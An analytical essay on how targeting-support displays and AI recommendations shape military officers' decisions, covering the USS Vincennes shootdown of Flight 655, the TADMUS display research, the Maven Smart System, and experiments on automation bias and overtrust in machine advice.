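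Showing the score to two decimal places in green type suggests a precision that it lacks. A less misleading screen would show past results, for example that 14 of the last 20 buildings with similar scores in this district proved to be depots. Collecting those results takes drone flights and analysts' time, and 20 cases still leave a wide margin of error.

Designers also have to decide how to show uncertainty. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* describes two ways of marking it on a tactical map when software has identified the targets. One is a label, and the other is a dot that shows further information when the user hovers over it. The dot crowds a busy map less, but a hurried user may never hover over it and could miss doubts that a label would keep in view.

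### The age and source of the data

Even a perfectly calibrated score reflects only the data used to compute it. If the newest photograph of the warehouse in the file is fourteen months old, a score of 0.91 is the probability that the building held ammunition when the photograph was taken.

A poor design shows the date on which the software last processed the file, so a record refreshed this morning looks current even if the evidence is old. A better design shows the age of the newest observation that supports the identification, beside the score. It should state the age directly, such as "14 months old", so that the reader doesn't have to work it out from a date. The screen should also show where each piece of evidence came from, because a commander could mistake three reports that the warehouse is a depot for strong confirmation when all three rely on the same informant.

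This feature slows the approving officer very little. Most of the work comes earlier, because every program that copies, merges or translates a record has to preserve the original date and source, and old databases may not contain them. An automatic expiry date would be stricter, but a single limit would not suit all targets, since a bridge will probably still be there after a year, while a truck's position may be useless after ten minutes. The right limit for the warehouse depends on how quickly its use can change. Blocking approval until a drone has taken a new photograph will delay some strikes on real depots.

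### The airliner on the Vincennes's screens

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and weapons, had tracked the airliner accurately throughout. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what the crew could have seen.

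Captain William Rogers and his senior officers faced four large screens. The screens showed the airliner's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only as a number on smaller read-outs at individual consoles. To find out whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to select it, remember the number and compare it with a later one. Operators could add text labels to symbols on the large screens, and one labelled the airliner an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew. The officers could therefore see the mistaken label on the large screens, but not the altitude readings that counted against it.

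The label came from a transponder code, which an aircraft sends in reply to a radar signal. The airliner sent only a civilian code, but a petty officer's separate read-out briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the zone from which his equipment accepted replies did not move with it. The zone stayed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and the inquiry concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code. The read-out did not make clear where the code came from, and the main computer never linked it to the airliner.

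The task force's guidance required crews to designate every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy" by default, wording that General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, later undertook to correct. The displays also made innocent behaviour look odd. The civilian air corridor was 20 miles wide, but the screen in front of Rogers's air-warfare adviser showed it as a single line. Rogers counted the aircraft's position, 3 or 4 miles off the centre, against it.

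When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, an operator began reporting that it was descending. The tapes show that it climbed until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The inquiry suggested that the operator had misread range as altitude on his console, or had called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the reports on without checking. According to Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

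*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the then director of the Navy's history office, gives a different explanation. The airliner's track first had the number 4474, but the computer changed it to 4131 to match the number used by the frigate USS Sides. Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. By then, 4474 had been reassigned to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman, which was descending at that speed.

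The Department of Defense inquiry ruled out a mix-up in the data link, because no two aircraft had carried the airliner's number at once. But someone could still have asked about an old number. According to the inquiry's timeline, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. Vincennes later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although it had been flying at about 385. These figures fit Cox's account but do not prove it. The problem he describes is a design fault, because the computer reassigned a number that people were still using.

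The inquiry concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information "available to and used by" him, and that nobody on the American side had been negligent. It called Aegis's performance excellent and said Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. It recommended that the Navy rethink the large screens so that they could show altitude. Crowe asked for more work on the displays as a whole, so that a captain could pick out crucial information without looking back and forth between screens. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the cruisers' displays.

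It is uncertain whether a better display would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship, had not answered the warnings, and had taken off from a military airfield during a gunfight. The correct number was also within the adviser's sight, but he did not look down, which weakens the case against the display. The strongest evidence that the crew could have read the situation differently is that the captain of Sides saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. According to Cox, the captain did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information.

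The case also shows why it matters what a control requires its user to do. In the last minute before firing, the officer coordinating air defence pressed "engage" four times without choosing a weapon, and each time the console displayed "select weapon". This delayed him without making anyone check the target, although a prompt to confirm the altitude would have taken no longer to answer.

Aegis did not recommend targets or identify types of aircraft, so the case is evidence about displays and only indirectly about AI. Still, it makes the later Galić wording harder to apply. The correct altitude was available on board, but the captain normally left the consoles to operators better trained to read them, and the inquiry judged him by what they told him.

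### What the TADMUS research changed

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe the resulting display in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. They first watched experienced officers use the existing equipment in simulated crises, and some of the errors closely resembled those on Vincennes. Officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept to their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later.

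The researchers decided that their display should neither filter the data nor process it heavily. It would take what the ship already had and present it in a form that people could use quickly:

- An arrow beside each aircraft's data showed whether it was climbing, level or descending.
- A side view plotted its altitude and distance over time, so that nobody had to remember earlier readings.
- Alerts carried their age instead of the time at which they had occurred.
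- A panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, what remained unknown, and what the user had to assume in order to accept it.

Eight expert teams, each built around a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, then tried an earlier version of the display in a simulator. Each team worked through four crowded, ambiguous scenarios, two with the prototype beside the usual equipment and two with that equipment alone. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts in the early and middle parts of a scenario, as judged by five independent experts. The difference had disappeared by the end, perhaps because the important contacts had become obvious. Teams with the prototype also took more of the required defensive actions in time and used less of their conversation to pass basic data.

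These results support the claim that a display can improve people's decisions without any change in their skill, because each team served as its own comparison. They are weaker evidence that a display could prevent another Flight 655, because Morrison and colleagues measured readiness against real threats and did not report how often teams wrongly attacked a harmless aircraft. They found no difference in how often teams warned aircraft or illuminated them with fire-control radar. In a questionnaire, the officers said they believed the evidence panel would help to avoid attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. The study also couldn't separate the effects of individual panels, so it cannot show what an altitude arrow alone would have achieved.

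The trial also gave some idea of the better design's drawbacks. Officers used the quick graphic panels most and found the mostly text panels harder to use. They valued the evidence panel when the data conflicted and they had time to read. They had little use for a module that compared an aircraft with templates of known threats, and the researchers dropped it. Officers also asked to be able to override the software's priorities and threat assessments. In the warehouse example, this suggests putting the photograph's age on the main screen, where an officer will see it at once, and the longer case for and against one click away.

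### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the US military has been working on since 2017 (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). Much of what the public knows about it comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026. The Wire China, introducing an interview with her, describes the system as integrated into all US military commands.

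According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven, including satellite images, video, radar and infrared. Maven can also add location data from mobile phones. Computer vision models look for aircraft, tanks and other equipment, and highlight notable changes in their location. The results appear on a map that outlines potential targets in yellow and marks friendly forces and no-strike sites, such as schools and hospitals, in blue. A person reviews the potential targets.

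*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, describes how Maven also identifies which aircraft, carrying which munitions, is closest to a target. A person can then start the attack with one click. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. The system has handled far more targets a day since large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, were added.

An officer can see more quickly on the coloured map than in a list of coordinates that a yellow outline lies next to a blue one. But a protected site appears in blue only if somebody has entered it in a database and kept the entry current. If a clinic moved into an empty shop last month and nobody recorded it, the map shows an ordinary building, and an officer used to seeing protected sites in blue may assume from the missing colour that the building is not protected. A map that distinguished "checked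 and found clear" from "never checked" would avoid this, but it would require much more checking and a third colour over most of a city.

Manson's best-known example is an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, then came round to it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen. His interface had two of the features already described, one-click acceptance and little visible evidence for each recommendation. Manson concludes that people are gradually losing the ability to verify what the system gives them.

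The anecdote concerns one soldier and does not show how many of the targets he accepted were wrong, so it does not prove that he made bad decisions. He may have come to trust the system because it had usually been right, which would justify some of that trust. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, discusses how well such systems perform in battle, but according to its introduction, key details remain largely hidden from the public. Outsiders cannot distinguish well-founded trust from habit without figures on errors.

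It is also unclear what "accept" did. GZERO Media attributes much of the gain in speed to the "find and fix" stage, before anyone authorises a strike, so the targeter may only have been passing candidates to a later reviewer, who could catch his mistakes. But unless the file records how long he looked and what he opened, the reviewer sees only that a trained soldier accepted the target, and may count this as a second, independent opinion.

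## Experiments on human reliance on machine advice

In an experiment, researchers know which answers are wrong because they set the right ones themselves, whereas outsiders can't say how many of the targets that the Maven user accepted were wrong. The researchers typically ask someone to identify a target, offer advice that is sometimes wrong, and let the person change the answer. They can then count how often bad advice turned a right answer into a wrong one.

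Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, such as when an officer strikes a furniture workshop because the software labelled it a depot. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software raised no alert. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it should be followed. The experiments described here mostly measure errors of commission.

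When a task has only two possible answers, advice that contradicts a person's first answer is right if that answer was wrong, and wrong otherwise. A person who often changes his answer may therefore be gullible or may be getting good advice, so the number of changed answers doesn't measure how many mistakes he made.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using a few identifying features. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the next ten rounds, they had either 10 or 7 seconds,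 and parts of the aircraft were hidden.

After most answers, participants received a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The text described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

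Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Advice that is randomly right half the time will contradict people in about half of the rounds. If almost nobody changed an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, participants deferred to the adviser in nearly half of the disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly examined how reliance varies with knowledge of AI. They combined familiarity, experience and two quiz questions into an index of each person's AI background. With other characteristics held at their averages, people with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent for people higher on the index, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most background. The researchers see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate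 how well they understand it.

If this is right, a short introductory course on AI could make officers rely on it more before a longer one made them rely on it less. But the survey compared different people at one time rather than following anyone through a course. Only 25 people in the whole sample answered both quiz questions correctly, so the top of the curve is also based on few participants.

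The other effects were mostly small. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by 1.7 percentage points. Harder rounds raised it by 3.5 points. These rounds had a shorter deadline, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of having less time. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

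The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by listening to a supposedly trained adviser. The survey is therefore good evidence about who is readier to follow advice, but weak evidence that people follow it too much. Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public by saying they saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently, but they found one in their next experiment.

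### The same task at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or younger.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, civilians followed it in an estimated 18.2 per cent of rounds and cadets in 8.3 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. The raw figures reported are lower, at 9.0 and 3.9 per cent, but they appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. On either measure, cadets made the error less than half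 as often as civilians.

The cadets had also got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. If that advantage carried over, the cadets had more correct answers that bad advice could lead them to change, which makes their low error rate more impressive.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the text described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. The young civilians did not respond significantly to either difference. The cadets' behaviour looks more like calibrated reliance, relying on a system when it is likely to be right and checking or rejecting it when it is not. In this experiment, however, the description did not indicate accuracy, because the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other.

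Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the cadets' better results, but concede that they cannot prove it. Their own statistical model gives some reason for doubt, because once it accounted for group, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow bad advice. The difference could come from West Point's teaching, the kind of people it admits, or how seriously the cadets took the task. The civilians also came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI tools spread widely in between. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to assign some cadets to it at random and compare them with the rest.

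The result is a better guide to commanders' behavior than a survey of the public, but an imperfect one. The cadets were about 23 years old and had not yet held a command. They judged ten pictures in a session that typically took 12 minutes, and their mistakes had no lethal consequences. An experienced commander may know more about how identifications fail, but may also have stopped expecting bad recommendations after approving hundreds of sound ones. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other services, and mid- and late-career officers.

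### Kill decisions after random advice

In the aircraft task, participants had a guide to compare with the picture. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested what people do when they have nothing to check the AI's advice against.

Their participants took part in a simulated drone mission with 12 destinations. Before it began, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. At each destination, participants saw eight aerial photographs, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. Each photograph was marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose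 whether to fire a missile.

The robot's introduction included a warning that the robot could make mistakes. In fact, its opinions were unrelated to the photographs. It disagreed with participants half the time, whether they were right or wrong. Participants never learned the correct answers. The researchers ran the experiment first with undergraduates and then with a more varied group online.

| Result | 135 undergraduates | 423 people online |
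|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct identifications before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct identifications after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In trials where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by 18.3 points in one group and 23.7 in the other. People almost always kept their answers in the remaining trials, so the loss across the whole mission was about half as large.

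Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed also became about 16 points more confident, although the agreement was random and gave them no information. An officer who already leans towards a strike may likewise take a worthless confirmation as a reason to skip the drone pass. Undergraduates who switched to the robot's answer were no more confident afterwards, at about 48 out of 100, and made some of their decisions to kill while doubting that they had the right target.

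Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust, and the robot did not deserve to be followed, but following it was reasonable given what the participants believed. They knew their memory of a photograph was shaky, had heard that the robot could process such images, and could not discover that it was guessing. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people treat advice they cannot check than of whether they check advice when they can.

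Ames is in much the same position, with one line of text, 20 seconds and no photograph. The experiment suggests that a general warning about the system's mistakes would not help him much, because participants received such a warning and still deferred to the system in most disagreements. Young civilians in the aircraft task followed wrong advice far less often when they had a guide to compare it with. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but both are consistent with the idea that giving people a way to check advice protects them better than warning them.

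Holbrook and colleagues are cautious about drawing military conclusions. They write that their task bears no resemblance to real threat detection, that it was not especially stressful, and that researchers should repeat it with people who have relevant expertise. A trained analyst would also have more information than the memory of a symbol seen for half a second.

More reassuringly, Holbrook and colleagues found that participants who first identified civilians were less willing to change their minds than those who first identified enemies. They infer that people may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire. But this protection depends on having first decided that the people on the ground are civilians. An officer whose software nominates the warehouse as a target has usually formed no such view, because he had no reason to look at the building before.

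### Advice about the value of lives

A commander who has identified a military target must still weigh civilian harm against military advantage. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a machine can also influence judgements about the value of lives, and whether long acquaintance with the machine changes that influence.

For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence, analysed threats and helped to validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. The options ranged from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths) to saving all the soldiers and sacrificing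 all the civilians (about 4 million deaths).

Each cadet first answered without advice. A robot or human assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The proportion was 48.8 per cent among cadets advised by the robot and 47.6 per cent among those advised by the human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Of the 30, 16 returned to their original answer and 14 ended with a different one.

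The figures for robot and human were nearly identical, which fits the West Point result, where the type of adviser hardly mattered. If officers follow a person as readily as a machine, the case for treating AI advice differently has to rest on something other than persuasiveness, such as how many recommendations the software produces and how hard they are to question. However, the group with a human assistant was small, and neither experiment shows that the two kinds of adviser are equally persuasive in every setting.

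Some cadets might have changed their answers simply because someone asked them again. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a third group that answered three times without advice. The dilemma also leaves out much of a proportionality decision, because it has no particular target, no uncertain forecast, and no military advantage apart from the soldiers' lives. The experiment shows that cadets' stated priorities can change, but not that an officer would accept more civilian deaths in a real strike.

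The experiment also indirectly suggests that the first recommendation did not anchor the cadets strongly, since nearly all of them moved away from it after hearing the second. But they had written down their own answers before receiving any advice. An officer who reads "two civilian deaths expected" before he has thought about the strike has no answer of his own to start from. The aircraft and drone experiments also asked for an answer first, so none of these experiments tests what happens when the machine's suggestion comes first, as it does on most targeting screens. A direct test would show two groups of officers different casualty estimates for the same strike, then give both groups the same video and ask for their own estimates.

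### Drone video and its interpretation

People can also over-rely on aerial video, even though it gives no explicit recommendation. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023), a case study rather than an experiment, examines four American and Israeli military operations between 2009 and 2021 in which investigators linked civilian deaths to the use of aerial images.

On 29 August 2021, American forces followed a white Toyota Corolla through Kabul because they believed it carried a bomb for an attack on the airport. A drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military investigation attributed the error to a misreading of intelligence that included eight hours of drone video. On 16 July 2014, Israeli drone operators in Gaza mistook several children for Hamas operatives, and the attack killed four and injured four others. The Israeli investigation blamed misinterpretation of the drone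 images.

Krebs groups the problems under three headings. Technical limits include the edges of the camera's view and missing colour or sound. Cognitive biases include confirmation bias, which is reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Other problems, such as automation bias, come from how people and the equipment interact. A viewer can easily overlook all of these because the video seems to show the place itself. If analysts already suspect that a car carries explosives, someone loading containers into it looks like a bomber, and several more hours of video may only make them more confident.

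Eight hours of footage did not prevent the Kabul strike, which suggests that more time and more images are not enough to prevent errors. But Krebs calls her evidence anecdotal, and she chose cases in which an investigation had already found errors. Nobody can say how often video misleads without also examining comparable operations in which it helped a crew recognise civilians and call off an attack. Krebs does not argue that armed forces would decide better without video. Her cases have one advantage over laboratory experiments, which is that the people who misread the images were military personnel in real operations.

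### Distrust, explanations and very accurate systems

Officers can also do harm by rejecting good advice, such as a correct warning that a building is a school. Kahn and colleagues count this behaviour, which they call algorithm aversion, in 45.1 per cent of the civilians' rounds and 44.4 per cent of the cadets'. They report that it was much more common than following bad advice, and conclude that people discount correct advice more readily than they accept incorrect advice.

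These figures probably do not measure distrust. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, and about 45 per cent of those rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580. The percentages are based on 1,592 rounds, so they seem to include every round with advice, even those in which correct advice confirmed a correct answer and left nothing to change. Only about half of these rounds had correct advice, so if the 45 per cent aversion rate measured distrust, participants would have rejected correct advice nine times out of ten. More plausibly, many of them were already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

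Experiments in which the advice is right only half the time cannot measure the harm caused by distrusting good advice, because a competent person should ignore advice that poor. To measure that harm, researchers would need to give people a system that outperforms them and count the errors they make by overruling it. Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes as a real example of algorithm aversion, saying that the Aegis system correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. However, Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so the crew ignored correct data rather than a correct recommendation.

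Over-reliance remains a problem even with better software. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that users who rarely see a system fail stop looking for failures.

A more accurate system can still be safer when its users catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that one system makes 1 mistake in 100 recommendations and its users catch 20 per cent of mistakes, while another makes 20 in 100 and its users catch 70 per cent. On average, 0.8 mistakes per 100 recommendations get past the users of the first system and 6 get past the users of the second. The first system is much safer, but its users still miss most of the mistakes it makes, so a force can't rely on the officer to catch them.

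Explaining a model's advice can increase misplaced trust instead of reducing it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that this can happen when explanations are too simple or too demanding to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. In the warehouse example, the screen might show "ammunition store, because of wide loading doors and frequent lorry traffic". The officer would learn why the model chose the label, but those reasons, though true, would be equally true of a furniture workshop. The explanation would make the label more convincing without giving him a way to test it.

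### Loss of skill

People who rely on software for long enough may lose the ability to do the work without it. Krebs lists this de-skilling among the risks of human-machine interaction. It is a serious concern in targeting because the argument for keeping a person in the process assumes that the person can recognise an error. But investigators cannot detect a decline in skill over years by examining single operations.

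The experiments do not show how long-term use of the software affects analysts' ability to work without it. Most of them lasted a single session. Tossell and colleagues worked with cadets for three months but reported changes in their moral judgement, not in their ability to analyse a target unaided. The cadets were also beginners, whose skills were probably improving. A proper study would test experienced analysts without the software before and after many months of using it, and compare them with colleagues who had continued to work by hand.

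In the aircraft survey, people who did badly during practice were more likely to change their answers after AI advice. This suggests that analysts who noticed their skills weakening might rely on the software more, and so practise even less. That inference rests on differences between people, and nobody in the survey lost a skill.

### Which design changes have measured benefits

The best-supported remedy is to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied interfaces with cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick, automatic acceptance. Such an interface can delay the recommendation until the user has had time to consider the case, or show it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues report that these interfaces reduced over-reliance in a task about planning healthy meals. According to Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti's review also found that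 the most effective designs get users to examine the machine's output critically and verify it independently.

Planning a meal is very different from approving a strike, and Holbrook and colleagues only suggest that the method might work for life-or-death decisions. Their own results are a reason for caution, because every participant in the drone simulation answered before hearing the robot, and most still abandoned their answer when the robot disagreed. Thinking first may do little for someone who is unsure and has nothing to consult. It would make sense for a targeting screen to combine the pause with evidence, for example by showing Brandt the photograph of the warehouse and asking what she thinks the building is before the software's label appears.

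Making a machine adviser less human-like has a small effect on how often people follow it. In the online drone experiment, people changed their identification in 65.1 per cent of disagreements when a plain machine gave its opinion in a text box. The figure was 68.9 per cent with a talking machine and 67.9 per cent with an animated humanoid. A physically present robot was no more influential than one projected on a wall. Removing a friendly voice from targeting software has little downside, but it would leave most of the reliance on its advice in place.

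Telling users how thoroughly a system has been tested changes how much they rely on it, especially if they are cadets. Neither aircraft experiment could show that this improves their decisions, because the advice was equally poor however the system was described. Any benefit depends on the description being accurate for the conditions the officer is working in.

Among changes to the display, the TADMUS prototype has the strongest evidence from experienced officers, although that trial did not report mistaken attacks. Other remedies are still proposals. Krebs recommends telling decision-makers what an aerial image leaves out, drawing attention to disagreements about what it shows, giving more prominence to non-visual information, and training people in the limits of the technology. All four respond to failures that investigators found in real operations, but her cases cannot show whether the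 changes would have prevented them. It is also unclear whether putting a photograph's age beside the confidence score would help, because none of these experiments gave trained officers the same old photograph with and without its age and counted how many approved the strike.

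## When it is reasonable to rely on a system's output

Calibrated reliance means trusting a system only when it is likely to be right. It applies to each recommendation separately, so an officer can accept a system's advice as often as it is right and still rely on it badly. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an officer accepts 80 of its recommendations at random. He decides correctly in about 68 cases, compared with 80 if he had accepted every recommendation. To do better than the system, he needs some sign of which recommendations to reject, such as an old date on a photograph or a second source that disagrees.

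How certain a system's output needs to be depends on what the commander will do next. A one-in-four chance that an object is a rocket launcher easily justifies sending a drone for a closer look, because a mistake wastes only fuel and time, but it does not justify firing a missile. Additional Protocol I does not set a required probability, so the commander has to judge how much certainty each step needs.

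### What AI support can do better

The best argument for AI support is that it can find what people miss. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some round-the-clock footage went entirely unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Software can search all of this material and find a launcher or a family that nobody would otherwise have seen.

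Software also doesn't get tired, so it applies the same rule to the last image of a shift as to the first. *Point, click, destroy* describes an American drone strike that was about to begin when an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. When the team later tested Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This is a single case, and the review does not mention how many false detections the software made in the same footage. But a false alarm about a civilian would only have delayed the strike, which is far less serious than the death that the analyst's slowness could have caused.

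Consistency also makes mistakes harder to catch, because two headquarters running the same model will tend to misread the same photographs. Two analysts will often misread different ones, so one can catch the other's mistake.

Some advocates also expect software to forecast civilian harm more accurately. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that Lauren Spink of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record. Israeli officials have claimed that AI already gives them better estimates of collateral damage. An article in Just Security, published when the death toll in Gaza had passed 18,000, argued that the mounting casualties undermined this claim. The toll alone can't settle the question, because an army can forecast deaths accurately and still accept many of them. A proper test would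 compare the forecast for each strike with the number of people the strike killed.

Critics also doubt that developers design targeting systems to reduce civilian harm. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that developers optimise these systems for recognising patterns and nominating targets instead. A model trained to find launchers may be excellent at it but unable to count the people living nearby.

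### Is there a duty to use a better tool?

If a tool really is more accurate, a commander who leaves it switched off may be the unreasonable one. The argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A commander must take all feasible precautions to verify targets and to avoid or minimise civilian harm.
2. In the conditions of this operation, the tool identifies targets or civilians more accurately than the staff can without it.
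3. Using the tool is feasible.
4. Using it would lead to better decisions about what to strike.
5. A commander who does not use it therefore fails to take a feasible precaution.

The legal premise is sound. It restates article 57, and the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia expected commanders to direct their forces to use available technical means. This duty covers equipment a force already has and does not require it to buy the best software on the market. A commander who has a duty to use a tool also doesn't have to follow its output. If the system marks a building as a school and the commander then sends a drone and finds a barracks, overruling the system is a proper use of it.

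Whether use is feasible depends on having the right data and a model suited to the task, as well as owning the software. According to *Point, click, destroy*, training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and in 2021–22 the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to two dozen for use in Ukraine. When the team tried to build a model that could detect submarines, it found that the navy's patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after each mission. In a new theatre of war, a suitable tool may not exist for some time.

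The other two premises, about accuracy and better decisions, carry most of the argument and are harder to establish.

### How accurate Maven has been

Published accuracy figures for Maven are scattered and mostly old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an early one, citing the news site Defense One. The more recent *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) attributes its figure to Defense Department data. Several others come from Katrina Manson's 2026 book, as reported in reviews and in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarizes an investigation that used the book.

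| Period or place | Published figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One week into combat trials, around the end of 2017 | About 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use in Somalia, from late 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| First-generation models in new terrain, no exact date | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
| Afghanistan and the Philippines, no exact date | 70% in Afghanistan, 30% in the Philippines | *Point, click, destroy* |
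| Ukraine, long after deployment in 2022 | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Article of March 2026 | Roughly 60% | Livingstone |

The last figure is probably older than the article. Bloomberg had reported in 2024 that Maven recognised a tank about 60 per cent of the time, while human analysts in the army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. None of these figures clearly describes the software that, according to CSIS, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026. Maven may have improved a great deal since those measurements, but outsiders can't confirm that it has.

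The figures also measure different things. As in the depot example, a model that recognises most targets can still be wrong in most of its detections. At ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections. If that area held 20 launchers and the software found them all, only about 2 per cent of its detections would be right. Filters and people remove many of these raw detections before anyone considers a strike.

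Even a correct detection doesn't establish that the object is a lawful target. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria, in 2019. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected the vehicle but didn't reveal who was in it, and the mistake was treating it as a threat.

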